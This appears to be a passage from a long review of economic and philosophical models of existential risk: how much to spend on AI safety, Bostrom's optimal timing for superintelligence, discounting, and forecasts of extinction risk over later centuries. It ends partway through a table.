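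With this correction, the optimal spending would also be zero in most of the simulations with risks below 2%. But with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year, still without counting future generations.

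Jones's $100 billion a year can also be worth spending at lower levels of risk if the money is more effective. Over ten years it would cost $1 trillion. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, that is worth spending if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points. In the baseline model, it would lower that risk by only about a third as much.

### From small risks to the death of everyone

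Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from choices about small risks. A worker who wants an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. As the amount rises, people have to give up things that matter more to them, and many could not raise the money at all. Jones's model allows for this because each further loss of consumption hurts more as people spend more on reducing risk, but the opening calculation does not.

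This problem affects Shulman and Thornley's result less. Their package costs about $1,200 per American over ten years and reduces each person's risk by at least 1 in 1,800, which is much closer to the choices economists have studied.

It is less clear that preventing extinction is worth the sum of what individuals would pay to avoid their own deaths. The economist Judith Chevalier questions this assumption, as does Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. People might pay more to save everyone, because they care about their children or humanity's achievements. But they might pay less if much of their usual reason for paying is to avoid leaving their families behind.

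Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, draws evidence from government spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the country's population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies for the same period. At $0.75 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's package would fail a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions, but would pass if it lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the government discounted at 3%.

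But a low cost per life saved doesn't prove that the government puts a low value on life, since a government willing to pay $7.5 million to save a life may still find a way to do it for $0.75 million. To show that it undervalues life, we would need to know that more spending could have saved more lives for less than $7.5 million each. Chevalier assumes this by treating each extra dollar as equally effective. She also cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so low spending may reflect weak political pressure or a poor understanding of small probabilities.

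The values used in these calculations also come from rich countries. Chevalier reports that estimates for Europe are about half those for the United States, in line with average incomes. A programme that passes a cost-benefit test in the United States could therefore fail it in a poorer country, even if it reduced everyone's risk equally. The lower values reflect that people there have less money to spend on safety, and don't imply that their lives matter less.

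Nations that pay nothing would still benefit from a lower global risk, so each has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Shulman and Thornley see an opportunity for countries to share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them. Chevalier is less optimistic about AI, because if the United States accepts costly limits on development, other countries might take more risks to gain the economic benefits.

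### How much risk the money removes

Neither calculation uses evidence to estimate how effective the spending would be. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-percentage-point figure by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world that fit what we know, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Jones chooses a wide range of values for ξ. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* says that the missing quantity is risk reduction per dollar, and that people who work on AI safety often accuse one another of increasing the danger.

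Published assumptions about how much risk a billion dollars would remove differ enormously. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate implies that an average billion removes about 0.014% of the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In Jones's baseline, a billion removes about 0.001% of AI risk, roughly 900 times less than the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. Some of the gap may reflect falling returns, because the first billion should do more good than the hundredth, but much of it comes from different guesses.

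Some ways to reduce AI risk would mainly delay AI's benefits rather than cost money. Lashkari argues that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, claiming that the only known method is to slow AI progress dramatically, but this ignores safety research. If a proposal does slow AI, a cost-benefit test has to include the benefits that people lose through the delay, such as the medical advances that Jones weighed against extinction risk in a 2024 model.

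*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates some of these losses by modelling policies that move computing power from customers to safety research. One policy reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13% and leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe. Another reduces it by 4.7% and leaves a 9% risk. Both risk figures depend on the paper's estimate of how productive safety research is, which is uncertain and also affects the spending calculations.

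### Passing the test or beating the alternatives

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. If Shulman and Thornley's package reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is good value for a government that spends up to $10 million per life saved on road safety. Counting everyone in the world, the package saves at least five million lives on average, at up to $80,000 each. If it reduces risk by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still four times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill use as the cost of saving a life with bednets.

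The cheaper parts of the package may be much more cost-effective. If the $20 billion for nuclear and AI risk lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points on its own, it would save a life for about $4,000.

The gap between the two standards is wider for a programme that spends $100 billion a year for ten years. It passes the American test if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. To save as many lives as the same money would if spent on bednets, at $4,000 per life, it would have to lower the risk by about 3 percentage points, which is three times the total risk in Jones's baseline. Health charities could not spend $1 trillion and still save a life for every $4,000, so the comparison matters mainly to donors with smaller sums. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive now could therefore support government spending on AI safety and still give their own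 money to buy bednets.

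## The case for faster technology: the cost of delay to people alive now

Nearly all people alive today will die of disease or old age within a century, and a technology that prevented those deaths would save more of them the sooner it arrived. Someone who counts only the interests of existing people may therefore accept a substantial risk of extinction to get it earlier.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this case for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In 2003 he argued that total utilitarians should accept very long delays for the sake of safety, but here he adopts a person-affecting view, which focuses on people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in an operation but will certainly die without one, so waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

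### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

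(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Both limits hold only if a successful launch is certain to deliver the extra years. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that it raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, and life expectancy otherwise stays at 40. People can then expect 176 years after a successful launch, and the limit drops to 77%.

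### How long to wait for safer AI

There are other options besides now and never. If safety research lowers the risk by a steady fraction each year, waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom calculates expected remaining life as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − pe^(−at))/m₁.

Here t is the number of years until launch, p is the risk of launching today, and a is the rate at which research lowers that risk (10% a year gives a = −ln 0.9 = 0.105). The yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The first term is the expected number of years a person lives before launch. The second is the chance of living until launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years a person can then expect to live.

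Waiting raises life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + a).

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%, whatever the starting risk. Below it, the extra safety no longer makes up for the people who would die waiting. If research lowers the risk by 50% a year, waiting pays until the risk reaches 3.4%, because each year of research achieves so much more. Bostrom gives these optimal delays:

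| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and research makes slow but useful progress. If research makes no progress, waiting does not reduce the risk, so launching immediately is better even at a risk of 95%.

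However, the model assumes too many deaths during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million out of eight billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come towards the end of that period. At a death rate of 0.78%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay would actually be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as the present population aged.

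### Why discounting can favour delay or speed

Pure time preference, δ, reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only 32.6 years of present well-being, and 40 years are worth 18.2. If life is no better after launch, this discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch from 97% to 44%. If superintelligence also has only a 10% chance of extending life, the limit falls to 7%. The argument for accepting very high risks therefore depends on how much people value years centuries away.

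But superintelligence might also make life better, for example by curing chronic illness or ending poverty. If life after launch is twice as good, the limit at 3% is 72%. The table shows how discounting changes the best delay for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| δ | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
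| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If life is no better after the launch than before it, a higher discount rate favours waiting. The launch can only make the years just after it worse, because it might kill everyone. Its benefit is that people live longer, and most of the added years are far in the future, so discounting shrinks that benefit much more than it shrinks the immediate danger.

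If life afterwards is much better, the benefit starts immediately, and an impatient person doesn't want to postpone it. It follows from Bostrom's equations that a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch when

(1 − risk at launch) × quality of life afterwards > quality of life now.

If life becomes twice as good, the risk at launch must therefore be below 50%. The cases in the table meet this condition because the best launch date comes only after the risk has fallen to about a quarter. But if the starting risk is 80% and research lowers it by only 1% a year, the best launch date comes while the risk is still around 60%. Raising δ from 1.5% to 5% then lengthens the delay from 22 years to 31, even though life afterwards is twice as good.

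Many people would also value their next ten years more than an extra ten years at the end of a very long life, even without discounting. They might refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. When Bostrom allows for this with estimates from health economics, the 6.7-year delay in the table rises to 8.4 years.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) explains Jones's model to non-economists and extends it.

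In the simplest version, society runs a powerful AI for T years and then turns it off. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI is running, and the AI carries a yearly extinction risk h. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that society receives all the growth and faces all the risk at the start. Expected well-being is then proportional to

(1/δ) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × e^(−hT),

where c₀ is present consumption and u is the well-being that a year of consumption provides. Running the AI for longer makes survivors richer but lowers the chance that anyone survives. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/h times a year's consumption.

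Americans now value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the AI produces 10% growth at a risk of 1% a year, society should run it until that figure reaches ten. The time this takes depends mostly on η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value:

| η | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
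| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

At η = 2, a modest rise in income makes people unwilling to keep risking their lives for more. Even if the AI produced 30% growth, they should run it for only about five years. If growth were 10% and the risk were 2% a year, they should never turn it on, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

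Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite within a finite time. At η = 1, well-being has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. At η = 2, a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six times a year's present consumption, and a year of life with infinite consumption is worth seven times. Trading a safe future at today's standard of living for infinite consumption would therefore be worth an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. At η = 3, the limit is about 8%.

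Longer lives can justify much more risk than extra consumption can, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people grow richer. Jones therefore tests a version of the model in which AI halves the death rate. Suppose people discount at 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of dying. Their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 25% even if nobody became richer.

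Population growth has a similar effect for a total utilitarian. If AI raised the population by 1% a year, by helping people settle other planets or creating digital minds, the extra lives would fully offset a 1% yearly extinction risk. On a person-affecting view, those lives would not offset the risk at all.

### Why pure time preference can cancel out

Jones includes pure time preference, but it does not affect the best time to turn off the AI. The factor 1/δ multiplies the whole expression, so changing δ scales the value of every option by the same proportion.

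Ord (2024), in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, shows that this result doesn't depend on Jones's particular assumptions. Let V be the discounted value of the future without a risky technology. Suppose the technology would make life k times as good at every future date, and humanity has a probability s of surviving its development. Developing it is then worth s × k × V. It is better than doing without it if

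s × k × V > V, or s > 1/k.

V cancels, so the acceptable risk doesn't depend on the discount rate, the size of the population or the later risk of extinction, provided that the technology doesn't change them. A philosopher who sets δ at zero and an economist who sets it at 3% should therefore accept the same risk. Both should accept up to 50% if the technology doubles the quality of life, and up to 90% if it improves it tenfold. Ord finds the 90% limit "a little disconcerting".

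He points out that this limit applies only if the alternative is never getting the technology. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a shop nearby sells one for a dollar. Similarly, it makes little sense to accept a 90% risk if a slower approach would bring the same benefits more safely.

But the discount rate matters again when the choice is between launching now and launching later. Suppose a technology would double the quality of life at a 10% risk of extinction, and the risk afterwards is 0.01% a year. With no pure time preference, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the 10% risk by at least 0.004 percentage points. With a pure time preference of δ = 1% a year, the delay has to lower it by 0.4 points, a hundred times as much, because discounting makes the lost year a much larger share of the future's value.

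Discounting also affects Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, because in his model superintelligence lengthens lives rather than improving every year by the same proportion.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

Jones's simplest model has no economic growth when the AI is off, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. Houlden adds 2% growth from other sources. In the most affected case, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, society should no longer turn it on. The effect is small if extra consumption loses value quickly, or if growth from AI is so fast that 2% is small by comparison.

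Houlden also looks at a six-month pause before turning on an AI that produces 30% growth at a risk of 1% a year. Safety research during the pause is assumed to lower that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value fairly slowly and either the discount rate is low or the research achieves the larger reduction. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%, and when it isn't worthwhile, it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

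When society can choose the length of the pause, the answer varies widely. If the yearly risk falls at a rate of 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Houlden first concluded that pausing was worthwhile only if research made rapid progress and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption lost value slowly. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had made it miss better solutions, and that pausing is worthwhile in more cases once the error is corrected.

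### Future people and present preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly to what Bostrom leaves out, rather than to his calculations. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a person-affecting view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving future generations for later work, which might come too late.

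In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom responded to similar criticism by saying that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be part of a more complex moral view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their existing citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic argued that most politicians would surely think it terrible if everyone became infertile, even if all existing people went on to live happy lives.

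The same critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had followed the model. If they had believed that a dangerous experiment offered a small chance of very long life, they might have gambled everyone's survival on it. When people could gain 1,400 years of life and lose 40, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble under the model. A series of such gambles would probably have ended humanity long ago, and under the model the loss of everyone born since would not count.

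Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that they may want their children to be happy, the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom argues that grandparents who care about their grandchildren have a reason to prefer delay, but younger people who care about their parents have a reason to prefer speed, so the two effects may roughly cancel. This argument leaves out the wish that humanity continue after everyone now alive has died. If many people have that wish, even a policy that aims only to satisfy existing people's preferences should give some weight to later generations.

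Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a risk with everyone's lives without consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers a related objection by saying that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it. A patient decides whether to have an operation but still benefits from knowing the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give an AI company the right to act on the result, because the company would be risking the lives of eight billion people who haven't agreed.

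### Killing 97% to extend the lives of the rest

Another objection is that Bostrom's model treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives, although most people would find the second monstrous. This follows from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills.

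The objection becomes stronger if future people matter even slightly, because the second launch, like the smaller of Parfit's two wars, leaves survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who thinks the certain killing is monstrous and cares at all about later generations should therefore think the gamble is worse.

Bostrom replies that his simplest model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These are reasons why the certain killing might be worse than the gamble, but they don't show that the gamble is acceptable. The problem also arises in the models with safety progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch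 is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

### What an extra year or two must achieve

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies coordinate on the pace of progress. Such coordination might delay the most dangerous systems by a year or two. Bostrom's model can be used to calculate how much safer that delay must make the launch for people alive now to benefit.

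With no discounting, a delay of d years breaks even if it lowers the risk by

(e^(m₀d) − 1) × (1 − p − m₁/m₀).

For a one-year delay and a starting risk of 20%, the required reduction is 0.0253 × 0.771, or about 2 percentage points. The table gives the required reductions, in percentage points, for one-year and two-year delays. The last row uses the present death rate of 0.78% a year in place of the model's death rate before launch.

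| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 2.3 / 4.7 | 2.2 / 4.5 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 1.2 / 2.4 |
| δ = 3%, life equally good after launch | 2.2 / 4.6 | 1.9 / 4.0 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 0 / 0 |
| δ = 3%, life twice as good after launch | 3.8 / not possible | 3.5 / 7.2 | 2.9 / 6.1 | 1.2 / 2.6 |
| No discounting, present death rate | 0.7 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0.6 |

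A delay is easier to justify when the starting risk is high, because the people who die waiting would have had a smaller chance of surviving the launch. Research can also more easily remove a couple of percentage points from a large risk than from a small one. To be justified, a one-year delay has to remove only about a fortieth of the risk if it starts at 50%, but nearly half if it starts at 5%.

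The last row is probably a better guide to delays this short, since it uses the actual number of deaths each year. On that basis, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk to 19.4%. The required reduction would be larger if life after launch were also much better, because everyone would have to wait for that improvement.

The value of delay differs widely between people, which an average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old already has roughly the death rate assumed in the model after launch, so if quality of life stays the same, almost any reduction in risk makes a year's delay worthwhile. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to cut the risk from 20% to about 11%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the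 best delay.

Whether a year of research can achieve the required reduction depends partly on when the delay happens. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months and at 25% a year for the following year. A pause of 1.3 years at that stage would lower a 20% risk to about 10.5%, a much larger reduction than any row of the table requires. A year's delay before the system exists, when the risk falls by 5% a year, would lower it only to 19%, which is enough at the present death rate but not at the model's.

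He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best policy in the model is to skip those five years if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before release. This conclusion assumes that researchers learn much faster once they have the finished system, and that developers can keep it under control during the pause and resist pressure to release it.

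Bostrom thinks the simplest pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, but he puts that lead at only a few months. A delay of a year or two would therefore require companies or governments to cooperate. He warns that a badly designed pause could move research to less careful developers or become permanent, but he says a short agreement with inspections might work.

Anyone who gives even a little weight to future people should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives amounts to 12,500 for each person now alive. If each of those lives lasts 70 years and counts 1% as much as a present life, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay at a starting risk of 20% falls from 2 percentage points to about 0.26, even with the model's exaggerated death rate. If future lives count as much as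 present ones, it falls to 0.003 points.

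## Will existential risk fall in later centuries?

For anyone with little or no pure time preference, the value of safety work depends largely on whether risk will soon fall, which requires forecasting risk in later centuries. Researchers have good evidence about natural risk, but only expert judgement about the dangers people will create this century. For later centuries, they have little except arguments about which of those dangers will last.

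### Natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to calculate the limit on natural hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. If the yearly natural hazard h were constant, our species would have had an e^(−200,000h) chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed. At a hazard of one in 14,000 a year, that chance is about one in a million, so the true hazard is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the hazard is probably below that too. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century.

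Our record of 200,000 years is evidence of a low hazard, even though it might seem just to reflect luck, since only a species that survived long enough to develop science could make this calculation. If the hazard had been very high, the few species that did develop science would mostly have done so unusually early, and their records would be short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of luck with several models. In the simplest, correcting for it always less than doubles the limits. The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

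The fossil record also fits their limits. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species.

But the method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate leaves out how natural disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on power grids or global food supplies.

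The survival record is also much less useful for dangers people create. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the same one-in-ten standard shows only that the hazard since 1945 has probably been below 2.8% a year, or 94% per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. On those odds, if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the hazard in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit.

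Natural risk is therefore low enough to allow a very long future. But it is roughly 0.01% per century, so total risk could be that low only if there were almost no human-made risk.

### Estimates for this century

The best-known estimates are now fairly old. The Oxford conference's estimate of 19% dates from 2008, and Ord's estimate of one in six dates from 2020. Most of Ord's figure comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and he puts the risk from climate change at only one in a thousand.

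In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) took part in a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The median estimates for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 20% and 9%, respectively.

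In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was much higher, at 25%. People who choose to work on a danger probably think it more likely than others do, so the survey is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

The table shows the effective horizon each estimate would imply if yearly risk stayed constant forever and the evaluator had no pure time preference.

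| Source of estimate | Outcome | Probability | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 440 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 17% | 550 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1,300 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 7,800 |
| Summit participants, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 260 |

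Estimates of the risk from AI alone vary even more. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. At the extreme, the philosopher Émile Torres notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance that superintelligence annihilates humanity above 95%.

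### How far to trust these judgements

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that experts have very little data on such rare or unprecedented events, and that several dangers acting together are even harder to assess. Ord claims only that his estimates are of the right order of magnitude.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares predictions with outcomes on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also expected faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

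The two groups' short-term forecasts don't show whether 1% or 6% is closer to the truth. Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and people who predicted well were neither more nor less worried about extinction. The superforecasters were more surprised by AI, but that alone doesn't show that their 1% is too low.

Even specialists with a well-tested theory can misjudge a new technology. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. AI may be harder to assess because researchers can't run the decisive test safely. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that an AI pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. But they suggest that a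 model realistic enough to test it might be too complex to analyse, so a lack of scientific proof would not be good evidence of safety.

None of these estimates covers the period after about 2100. For judging risk in later centuries, their breakdown by cause is more useful than the totals, because some dangers may pass while others recur every century.

### Why risk might stay high

*High Risk, Low Reward* gives a general reason to doubt that risk will fall. People who think present risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Later technologies will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning, risk could rise.

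A recent example is mirror bacteria, synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

For risk to fall, protection has to improve much faster than the ability to do harm. Reducing risk from 20% to 0.1% per century means cutting the yearly hazard by a factor of about 220, and reducing it to 0.01% means cutting the hazard by a factor of more than 2,000.

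### Wiser institutions

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity.

Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would reduce risk by the amount required. Unity, for example, could reduce risk because a world government would care about everyone's safety, while a national government cares mostly about its own citizens. Thorstad assumes that each large nation has at least 5% of the world's population, so he calculates that uniting them would multiply the number of people each government cares about by at most 20. Only India and China are that large. The factor is about 24 for the United States and about 120 for Britain. But a government that cares 120 times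 as much about safety will not make the world 120 times safer, because each further reduction in risk tends to cost more.

He is also doubtful about patience. Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

A defender of the argument can reply that a few agreements dealing with the worst dangers might be enough, even if humanity doesn't become hundreds of times wiser in general. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that nuclear powers have cut their arsenals from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, but they also cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could still kill more than five billion people, and they note that important arms treaties have lapsed. Biologists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made them, which is encouraging, but governments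 and companies can ignore their appeal. These cases give reason to hope that risk will fall somewhat, but not that it will fall several hundredfold.

### Richer societies

As people get richer, they may also spend a growing share of their income on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The first version of Aschenbrenner's growth model, from 2020, shows how this could eventually drive existential risk towards zero.

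Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for expecting risk to fall, but he has several doubts. The 2020 model ties risk to consumption, as with pollution, whereas pessimists worry mostly about danger from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, which is why Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Finally, the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the cost to others.

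The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answers this by relating risk directly to the level of technology and how fast it advances. But it can't show that governments will spend what they should, because the weak political incentives that Shulman and Thornley describe don't disappear as countries grow richer.

### Settling space

A species spread over many planets could survive the destruction of one of them. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle space for this reason, and Elon Musk gives it as a motive for going to Mars.

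Thorstad agrees that space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, so removing it would barely change total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over Earth, and he thinks people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably also send it to other planets. Settling other star systems would give better protection, because any attack or infection would take years to arrive, but he thinks that is many millennia away.

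The political theorist Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that most settlements could be vulnerable as long as some were not. Long journeys would make war difficult and probably pointless, and would give a target time to prepare. Critics of space settlement such as Daniel Deudney worry about weapons that fire beams of energy between planets. Deudney accepts that even these would take time to reach targets in the outer solar system or beyond, but Rendall notes that a slow strike might be just as deadly. He leaves open whether such weapons could work between stars.

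Rendall compares distant planets to Europe and the Americas at a time when the ocean made war between them difficult. The comparison partly counts against him, because distance gives little protection against something that travellers bring with them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas.

How much settlement helps depends on whether disasters can spread. Suppose humanity has ten settlements, each with a 20% chance of destruction per century. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are destroyed in the same century is about one in 10 million. But if a hostile AI has even a 0.2% chance per century of reaching and destroying all of them, humanity's total risk is at least 0.2% per century.

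Thorstad's point about timing reduces but doesn't eliminate the value of a safe future in space. In his model, a very safe future still accounts for most of the value of cutting risk today, even if ten perilous centuries come first.

### AI as a possible end to the danger

*High Risk, Low Reward* does not assess whether AI will end the dangerous period, because Thorstad thinks the questions are too difficult to settle in one paper. His objections therefore do not address the argument that many people who expect risk to fall consider most important. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, examines the version of this argument in which humanity survives by building advanced AI that is aligned, meaning its goals match human intentions.

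The argument requires both that AI is mainly a transition risk, which ends once humanity has built superintelligence safely, and that superintelligence will then reduce the remaining dangers. Ord's estimates can show how much each claim contributes to the fall in risk. He puts the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the dangers are independent, the others together pose a 7.4% risk per century. The table uses his total as this century's risk.

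| What happens after this century | Later risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
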